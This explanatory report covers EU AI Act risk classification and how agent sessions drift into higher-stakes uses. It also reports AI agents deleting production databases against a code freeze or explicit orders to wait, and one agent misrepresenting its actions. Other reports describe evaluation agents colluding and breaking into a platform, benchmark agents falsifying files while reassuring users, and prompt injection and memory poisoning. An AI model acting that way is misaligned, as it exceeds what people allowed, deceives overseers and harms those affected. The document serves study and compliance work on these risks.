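# When an AI agent's session moves into a higher risk category: use-based classification and the detection of stakes at runtime

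## How AI rules sort systems by use

Risk-based AI regulation sorts AI systems into categories, or risk tiers, by how much harm they could do. A system's tier determines which duties apply to it, with heavier duties in higher tiers. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Many companies do something similar on a smaller scale when deciding which AI tools their staff may use.

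AI rules assign a system to a risk tier mostly by its intended use. Software that sorts CVs goes into a high tier and software that summarises meeting notes into a low one, even where both run on the same language model. This classification happens before anyone uses the system, which suits software with one job. But a general-purpose assistant stays in the same tier even when a conversation moves from formatting to a decision about somebody's livelihood.

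### Agents, models and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little human involvement between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses external software, runs intermediate steps without asking permission for each, changes things beyond the conversation (such as by sending an email or writing a file), and adjusts its plan to the results. According to the guide, the use of external software is the main difference between an agent and a bare language model. A tool call is a single action taken with that software, such as reading a file or making a payment. A session is one continuous conversation or task run, from the first instruction to the last output or action.

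The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary".

Two of those definitions are easy to confuse. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and can serve many purposes, such as a chatbot or an office agent, including its interface and tools. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted only systems. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing, the Act now regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.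 So when one company builds an agent on another company's model, both companies have duties, but different ones. The high-risk tier applies to the agent because the agent is the system.

The Act also assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells an office agent to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A teenager using a chatbot at home is neither. The Act's basic unit is the AI system, and none of Article 3's 68 numbered definitions is for a session or a tool call.

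### The four tiers

The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems form the second tier. They are legal but carry the heaviest duties, which cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a conformity assessment must show that these duties are met. The third tier carries only transparency duties. Its main rules, in Article 50, have applied since August 2026 and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content. All other systems are minimal-risk and have no duties specific to their tier.

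Obligations drop sharply from the second tier to the third. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The first must meet all the high-risk requirements and the second only Article 50, even though both may use identical technology.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without mentioning uses. Legislators assessed that combination once, when they chose which uses to put on the high-risk list, and nobody reassesses it for each system. Use therefore serves as a proxy for risk, which is convenient because a company can check the list to see how its system is classified.

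### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. Both depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

The first branch, Article 6(1), covers regulated products. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a standard example. In 2026 the legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude features that only assist the user or improve convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. They also moved machinery into a part of Annex I where the requirements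 come mainly from sectoral law.

The second branch, Article 6(2), is the relevant one for most office and consumer agents. It refers to Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The examples below follow the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and the Commission's illustrations of it.

| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching faces from stadium cameras against a database to find offenders |
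| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping an authority examine a visa application |
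| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research the law and apply it to a case |

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its specific use as well as its area. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text released for consultation in May 2026, treats the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. The list includes scoring a person's credit but not detecting financial fraud. It also leaves out rating a company from its balance sheet, as long as the provider does not intend the system for evaluating people's personal finances.

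Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. A provider who relies on the exemption must document the reasoning before sale and register the system.

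The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if the design changes significantly. But data-protection rules on automated decisions already apply to recruitment software.

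According to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, Parliament adopted its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The amendment was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament's (2026) own record of the text also gives 16 June. Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which appears to be a mistake.

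### Why the sorting happens before sale

The Act is a product-safety law, and EU product-safety law works this way for toys and lifts too. The manufacturer decides what the product is for, checks it against the requirements for that kind of product, writes the documentation and only then sells it. Checking before sale is practical because there is still one design, one responsible company and one set of documents for an inspector to read. Afterwards, thousands of copies may be in use by people who can't redesign them. Several of the high-risk duties also concern design choices, such as the selection of training data, that can't be changed during a conversation.

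The checklist for companies in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* follows the same logic. The provider determines whether the product is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, whether Annex I or Annex III applies, whether the exemption applies if the system falls under Annex III, and whether a transitional rule covers it. A provider could answer all of these questions without running the system. The draft guidelines state explicitly that a system need not be in use to be high-risk, and that the provider must classify it before placing it on the market.

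This approach assumes that somebody knows a system's purpose when it is sold. That is true of a lift, but much of a general-purpose agent's purpose comes later, from the user's instructions, and the draft guidelines need special rules for interpreting a broad description. The approach also assumes that the risk stays roughly as assessed, whereas an agent's capacity for harm depends on which files and accounts it can reach that day and whose they are. Finally, it assumes fixed roles, in which the maker decides what the product is for and the buyer uses it accordingly, but an employee can give an agent a new use by typing a sentence.

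Nannini and colleagues report that earlier legal scholarship had already found that agents strain the assumptions that risk is static and roles are fixed. They still think the Act's framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers lack guidance on applying it.

The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. But a review can take months, which is too slow for a session that may be over in twenty minutes.

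The Act's classification also works when one extra operation changes a system's class, provided someone planned the operation. In an example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is not a remote biometric identification system, but it becomes one if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The gate's designers know about the second comparison before they install the gate, whereas the provider of a general-purpose agent may not know in advance that the agent will perform an operation that changes its class.

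### Two sessions that change use

Two examples recur from here on. Each contains a tier crossing, which is the point in a session when the activity would belong in a higher risk tier than the one the system was approved for.

In the first example, a manager at a company that has approved an AI agent for general clerical work asks it to tidy a spreadsheet, which happens to list job applicants. The agent corrects the date formats and deletes duplicate rows. The manager then asks which applicants look strongest, and the agent scores and ranks them. Finally, the manager tells it to let the others know, and it emails the rejections.

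The session moves into the higher risk tier when the agent ranks the candidates. Tidying the file is at most a narrow procedural task, but point 4(a) of Annex III explicitly lists evaluating candidates, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. The stated worry is that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. The exemption in Article 6(3) would be hard to claim, since scoring people on their likely performance at work looks very much like profiling.

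Sending the emails doesn't raise the tier further, but it directly affects applicants. A ranking may do no harm until somebody acts on it, and a rejection is difficult to take back once sent. So the stakes (how much harm an error at this point could do, to whom, and whether anyone could undo it) rise again even though the tier stays the same.

Under the draft guidelines, having the manager check every email before it goes out would not affect whether the use falls within Annex III. Dividing the work among three linked agents, one to tidy, one to rank and one to write, might not change the classification either, because the guidelines treat linked agents as a single system when their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

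In the second session, a student at home asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with quadratic equations. After half an hour the student mentions not having slept for days, and a few messages later writes about not wanting to be alive. Neither message moves the chatbot into a higher tier under the EU's scheme, though most people would say the stakes rose at the last message, if not already at the one about sleep. The nearest entry in Annex III, point 5(d), covers systems intended for classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients, and nobody intended the chatbot for any of those. Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition, but the Act's definition requires biometric data, which a typed message is not. The chatbot therefore stays in the transparency tier throughout. A company could still assign such conversations to a higher tier in its own policy,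 and the session would then enter that tier at whichever message the policy specified.

The office session moves into a use that the law classifies as high risk, while the homework session becomes dangerous without entering any such category. A method that looked only for Annex III uses would detect the change in the office session but miss the one in the homework session.

Neither session is a case of behavioural drift, which is a change over time in how a system behaves. If the manager gave the agent the same spreadsheet and instructions in March and September, and the September ranking differed because the agent had accumulated memories in between, that would be drift. Nannini and colleagues treat drift as a separate legal problem. In the office session, the task changes, but the agent would have handled the new task the same way at the start. This matters to anyone buying monitoring software,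 because a tool that compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour could report that all was normal while the rejections went out.

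## How sessions move from low to high stakes

In the office session, the manager raises the stakes by asking for something new. But stakes can also rise when the user gives only one instruction. To detect the change early enough, a company has to know where it would appear in the execution path, the ordered record of an agent's steps in a session, with each step's inputs and outputs. Engineers usually call this record a log.

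### Four routes to higher stakes

The stakes of a session can rise in four ways. The user may move to a higher-stakes subject. The agent may reach a consequential action, such as a deletion or a payment, in a task that hasn't changed. Something the agent reads, or a message from another agent, may redirect it. Or a series of steps, each harmless on its own, may together cause harm.

The office agent could send the same forty rejection emails by any of these routes, and each would leave a different log.

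| How the stakes rise | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The user changes the subject | An instruction to correct the dates, a file edit, an instruction to rank the applicants and turn down the rest, another file edit, forty emails |
| The agent's plan reaches a consequential action | An instruction to "deal with the applications", then two file edits and forty emails with no further message from the manager |
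| Outside content redirects the agent | An instruction to summarise the applications, a call that opens a CV containing hidden text addressed to AI systems, forty emails that nobody requested |
| Harmless steps add up | Separate instructions to mark who lacks a driving licence, mark who lives over an hour away, move anyone with two marks to a second sheet, and send everyone on that sheet the standard letter |

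When the user changes the subject, the change shows in the wording of an instruction but may not show in the tool calls. The agent edits the same spreadsheet when it corrects dates and when it scores candidates, so a log of only tool and file names would contain two identical entries. In the homework session the chatbot calls no tools, so the messages are the only evidence.

When the agent's own plan leads to the serious step, the user's instruction is little help in detecting it, since "deal with the applications" could just mean filing them. The visible sign is a change from editing to sending tool calls, with no human message just before it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) links this kind of error to reduced oversight, which leaves agents more room to misread what the user wants.

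When an agent is redirected, its actions no longer match what the user asked for. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, therefore begins its risk assessment with the untrusted content an agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. If the agent takes in none, the guide puts the agent-specific risk near zero. That seems too low, because an agent can misread an honest instruction and delete something important.

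Planted text can also take effect much later. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which poisoned entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base steered its later behaviour. The log entry that explains a strange action may therefore be from a previous session.

Accumulation is the hardest of these to see. None of the instructions in the table's last row mentions evaluating anybody, and each might pass as clerical work, but by the end the agent has filtered job applications, which Annex III explicitly lists. A reviewer would notice this only by reading the instructions together or opening the second sheet.

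A check on outgoing email would catch all four sessions. But in most of them the agent judges the applicants before it sends any email, so the check would come after the session had entered the higher risk tier.

### Conversations that turn personal

Most of the published evidence on how conversations change comes from the companies that run the chatbots. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, which an automated tool sorted by type. The tool classed 131,484, or 2.9%, as affective, meaning that people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship for emotional or psychological reasons. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

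Anthropic noticed that in longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person had come for something else. This is direct evidence that sessions change type, but Anthropic doesn't give a rate. The rate can't be worked out from the 2.9% figure, which combines conversations that were personal from the first message with those that became personal later.

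The same study gives some reason to doubt that emotional conversations usually become more negative. It compared the first three and last three user messages in conversations with at least six. On average, people's wording became slightly more positive. But that average could hide a small number of conversations that went badly, and the study did not examine delusions or extreme patterns of use. It also covered only adults, so it has little bearing on a teenager with a homework problem.

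According to the University of Michigan, a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that around 6% asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because "personal advice" and "affective" are different categories. Bad advice on these topics can do serious harm, but a chatbot that advises one person about them will usually stay outside Annex III.

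### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health emergency while using ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
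| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Out of every million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. In each row, the share of messages is lower than the share of users, partly because people in distress also write about other things. If someone sends 200 messages, one alarming and the rest about cooking, they count toward the share of users, but only one of their 200 messages counts toward the share of messages.

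The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI describes all the figures as initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably because these events are so rare. It also has to tolerate some false alarms from its software to find enough of the real cases.

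Neither column shows how many conversations began harmlessly. A session that opens with a user announcing a suicide plan is high-stakes from the first message.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their complaint is the most detailed public account of a user's sessions moving from homework to crisis.

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, their son began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history. In October he used it to study for his driving test. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and his parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. They allege that by January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January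 to more than 300 a day by April.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's own software recorded the change as it happened. According to their figures, quoted by Tech Policy Press, the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The software assigned a confidence above 90% to only 23 of them.

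OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the company's answer to the complaint, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also argues he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Fortune (2025), in its account of the allegations, reports that the chatbot often failed to offer such resources. Both could be true, since ChatGPT could have made a hundred referrals across thousands of chats and still have often failed to make one. The two sides disagree mainly about what caused the death and who is responsible.

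The case is still open. It is one of several suits over ChatGPT listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). These suits now form a single coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, JCCP No. 5431, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. In July 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more and that the litigation might last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers leading the plaintiffs' side, an early step in such a proceeding (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more suits, filed in October, are likely to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling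 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

If the parents' account is right, the change took seven months and thousands of chats, and no single session contains all of it. Software that examined each chat separately might have found many that were serious from the start and few that became serious partway through, while the weekly count of flagged messages rose steadily. The earlier homework example compresses this kind of change into one evening, but it may be easier to see over several months.

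### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example is a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its training should have prevented.

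This makes changes of subject more dangerous, because a long conversation gives the subject more time to change, and by then the protection may be weaker than it was at the first message.

OpenAI has since reported better results. For its October 2025 update, it built a set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

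OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes internal tests in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The company also tested risk that spreads across separate chats, where a worrying remark in one changes the meaning of an ordinary-looking request in another. In those tests, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

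The weakness that OpenAI described in 2025 has probably shrunk, but these results don't show how often the newer models still fail, and OpenAI ran all of the tests itself. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 64% to 96%. The May tests must also be harder than the October ones or measure something else, because a score of 95% cannot rise by half.

### Agents that deleted things

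With agents, the best-known incidents involve a plan that reached a consequential action. Bisconti and colleagues recount three of them.

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a production database, the one a running service depends on. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody should be changing the software. The deletion affected records of more than 1,200 executives and companies, and the agent then misrepresented some of what it had done. In another case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, reportedly deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. In 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, a personal agent, had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval.

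In the Replit and OpenClaw cases, the agent took a step that a person had already ruled out. The log would contain both the restriction and the action that broke it, which is easier to check for than whether the task has become serious. The PocketOS case shows how much the stakes depend on what an agent can access. A company can usually recover from losing a database if it has backups, but this agent's access to the cloud infrastructure included the backups too.

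As with the homework session, none of these seems to move into a higher risk tier under the EU AI Act, because Annex III does not list deleting a company's database or a person's email.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that agents meant to work in isolation had been communicating with each other, and that many had joined the attack. In such a case, a single agent's log might be hard to understand without the messages it received from the others. Eight US states that sued OpenAI in October cite the incident, and Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

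### A test of gradual requests

Incidents become public because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often agents handle the same situation well. *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues, tests this more systematically with 157 series of requests set in a simulated office. Each series begins with ordinary file edits, and most later include a risky request. The scenarios draw partly on the high-risk areas in Annexes I and III, so some of the failures come close to tier crossings in the Act's sense.

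The agent works in a sealed copy of an office file system, where it can only list folders, read files and write files. The software saves every file before and after each turn. An agent fails only if it changes a file into a state that the designers defined in advance as unsafe. Its reply to the user doesn't affect the score, because an agent can send a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule or falsifying a training record. A company that logged only the conversation would miss such a failure.

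Agents produced the unsafe file 44.4% of the time across nine models and 1,403 scored results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In scenarios about humans losing control of AI systems, the overall rate was 93.3%, and every model's rate was at least 70%.

An agent can also get a low failure rate by doing nothing. Agents refused only five of 1,020 harmless control tasks, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the results overall, though it may partly explain one of them. GPT-5.3's failure rate fell to 3.8% when it ran through Codex, OpenAI's coding software, but it also did less of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 24.4% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, which was about as often as in the basic test. The software around a model can therefore change its risk a great deal or hardly at all, so a company can't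 assume that a result for the bare model applies to the product it has bought.

The 44.4% figure measures how often office agents fail once a risky request arrives. It doesn't estimate how often they do harm overall, because real users may seldom make such requests. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a gradual approach, since some agents might have complied just as readily if the risky request had come first. The models at both ends of the range are small and inexpensive, and newer versions may behave differently. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that agents will generally notice by themselves when office work has become high-stakes.

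### What agents do in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences. A high autonomy score means that the agent appears to be working independently rather than following explicit instructions.

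Most calls scored low on risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But Claude sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which is easier to test and undo than most work in law or medicine.

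The researchers also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Oddly, unsupervised trading scored only slightly higher for risk than sending meeting reminders, which scored 1.7. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements, and it could not tell whether the trades were real.

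Human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Anthropic found that humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. This is a problem if people are relied on to spot consequential steps, because a long plan offers more chances to reach one.

Claude Code gives a closer view because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is usually soon back in the conversation. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, which suggests they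 were still watching, though an interruption may come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

When people interrupted Claude Code, about 5% of the time it was to change the requirements. So users do change tasks mid-session, at least in programming, though most of these changes presumably concern features and file formats and don't raise the stakes.

### How often sessions cross into a higher tier

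A company would most like to know the base rate, which is the share of all sessions in which a tier crossing actually occurs. None of these studies measures it. They count users, messages, conversations and tool calls, and converting between these units requires more information.

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a share of weekly users, and the share of conversations that contain the warning signs could be much lower. If every user has twenty conversations a week, that share ranges from 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000, when only one of each affected person's conversations contains the signs, to 0.15%, or about one in 670, when all twenty do.

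Data on tool calls leave even more uncertainty about how many sessions are affected. Suppose every session had 50 calls, and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible. That makes two irreversible calls for every five sessions. If no session had more than one, they would affect 40% of sessions. If they were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, they would affect 0.8%. A company therefore can't tell from Anthropic's figure whether to expect an irreversible call in nearly half of its sessions or in almost none.

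An agent can also take irreversible actions without moving into a higher risk tier. If a shop has approved an agent to answer customers, it can send irreversible emails all day without leaving its approved use. The office session moves into a higher tier at the ranking, even though the manager can still discard it. Anthropic's method would probably count that step among the harmless 99.2%.

High-stakes moments therefore appear to be rare per message and per action, at least in two companies' products. It is not known how many of them began as something harmless, or how many followed each of the four routes.

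A company that runs its own agent could learn more about how often sessions enter a higher tier than its model supplier can. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into sessions, but the customer usually does. The customer could draw a random sample of sessions, have people mark the step, if any, at which each one entered a higher tier, and divide the number of sessions that crossed by the sample size. The sample would have to be large. If one session in 1,000 crosses, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no crossings. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need to find no crossings in about 3,000 sessions.

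## Classifying a general-purpose agent before deployment

The company that sells the office agent has to classify it before deployment, without knowing which sessions will turn into hiring decisions. It has to base the classification on what the agent can do, the uses listed in Annex III and its own descriptions of the product. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are the fullest guide to doing this. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the market surveillance authorities that enforce it will probably start from the Commission's reading.

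### Listing what the agent can do

The provider first needs to list the actions the agent can take, the data it can read, the systems it connects to and the people its output affects. In paragraph 11 of the draft, the European Commission expects providers to describe a system's functions and the contexts they intend it for, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". A list of tools would leave the intended use ambiguous, because "edits spreadsheets" covers both correcting dates and filtering out job applicants.

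Part of an inventory for the office agent might look like this. The last column applies the employment examples in the European Commission's draft to each use separately.

| Action | Data and connected systems | People affected | Status of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organise the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it | CVs, internal database | Applicants | Listed in Annex III, but exempt |
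| Acknowledge applications | Names and pronouns, email | Applicants | Listed, but exempt |
| Schedule interviews | Calendars, email | Applicants, recruiters | Listed, but exempt |
| Rank applicants | CVs, spreadsheet | Applicants | High-risk |
| Assign shifts by the availability staff have entered | Scheduling tool | Staff | Not listed |
| Assign shifts by punctuality and customer ratings | Scheduling tool, performance records | Staff | High-risk |
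| Polish the wording of a manager's finished promotion report | Personnel files | Staff | Listed, but exempt |
| Suggest flights and hotels | Travel sites | Staff | Not listed |

Small differences in use can change a system's classification. An AI system that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is high-risk. Software that helps workers by flagging possible mistakes stays off the high-risk list if only the worker sees the flags. If the employer sees them too, the software may count as performance monitoring, which is on the list. A single instruction to copy in the manager could make that change in an office agent.

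Even tidying a list of applicants needs some care. In an example about visa files, the Commission accepts marking exact duplicates as a narrow procedural task, as long as the system doesn't filter out or hide documents. The office agent, however, deletes duplicate rows, so if it mistakes two applicants called Maria Rossi for one person, it removes one of them from consideration.

The draft also indicates when filtering begins in the session in which harmless steps add up to it. According to the European Commission, "analysis that influences access to later stages operates de facto as filtering". So the agent has started filtering by the time it moves the twice-marked applicants to a second sheet, and arguably when it first marks who lacks a driving licence.

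Nobody can list every task that customers might give a general-purpose agent, so it is more practical to check, for each use in Annex III, whether the agent's actions and connections would let a customer do it. For example, if the agent has no access to personnel records, a manager can't easily use it to assign shifts by performance, though the manager could still paste the records into the conversation.

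### What counts as the intended purpose

An agent's classification depends on the purpose its provider has given it, so the ability to rank applicants doesn't settle it. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission looks for that purpose in contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Somebody therefore has to check the website and sales presentation against the legal terms for contradictions.

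Paragraph 12 contains the main rule for general-purpose systems. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. On this view, if a company advertises an agent for any office task and never mentions hiring, hiring is part of the agent's intended purpose.

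A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes them. The Commission wants limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". It does not reject disclaimers altogether, but a disclaimer fails if the rest of the material contradicts it, for example when the terms ban hiring uses but the home page shows the agent shortlisting job candidates.

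It is not obvious how this fits with paragraph 10, where the Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is "by definition, a use outside the intended purpose". If a misuse falls outside the intended purpose even when it is foreseeable, it seems odd that foreseeability should help to bring a high-risk use within that purpose.

The two paragraphs are compatible if the provider's description takes priority. Misuse is use that departs from what the provider intended, so a manager who ranks applicants with a product advertised for "any office task" is not misusing it. If all the provider's documents rule out evaluating applicants, the same request is misuse, even if it was predictable. On this reading, foreseeable uses matter when the description is open, but they don't override a clear exclusion. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission writes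 that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Annex III.

A footnote on recruitment fits this reading too. Under it, software for comparing tender offers is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person, unless it in effect selects or excludes the person rather than the proposal. The software's other capabilities don't matter because it has a definite stated purpose, which an agent for any office task lacks.

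The draft's general principles don't address the case where a provider excludes hiring in every document while its own usage data shows that many customers use the agent for hiring anyway. The exclusion would be clear and consistent, but an authority could reasonably doubt that the provider meant it.

Paragraph 12 also affects the homework chatbot, whose place in the transparency tier depends on whether its provider has properly excluded the uses in Annex III. If not, the chatbot could be high-risk, regardless of the student's crisis, because somebody might use it to screen job applicants or score borrowers.

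### Whether the user sets the purpose instead

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey are automatically high-risk because users can use them for purposes listed in Annex III. On one reading they are not, because the user chooses the purpose. DLA Piper notes that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25, the Act's rule on changes of responsibility.

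The software industry association BSA wants the Commission to adopt something close to this. In its formal response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that any customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose has modified its intended purpose and is responsible for the result. The provider may be unable to see or control what customers do with the product. BSA also wants the classification to take contractual limits into account, with examples of when those limits are sufficient.

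In September, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) sharpened the argument by objecting that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a system built for many purposes. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines would therefore turn a test of purpose into a test of capability. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

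The Act's wording gives BSA some support. Article 25 expressly covers a general-purpose system that is not high-risk until somebody changes its purpose, so the legislators must have expected such systems to exist. If paragraph 12 made every general-purpose system high-risk, that part of Article 25 would have nothing to apply to.

The 2026 amendments also support this view. The European Parliament and Council banned systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images and, separately, systems where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators can therefore write a test based on capabilities and safeguards when they want one, but they included no equivalent in the intended-purpose test that governs Annex III.

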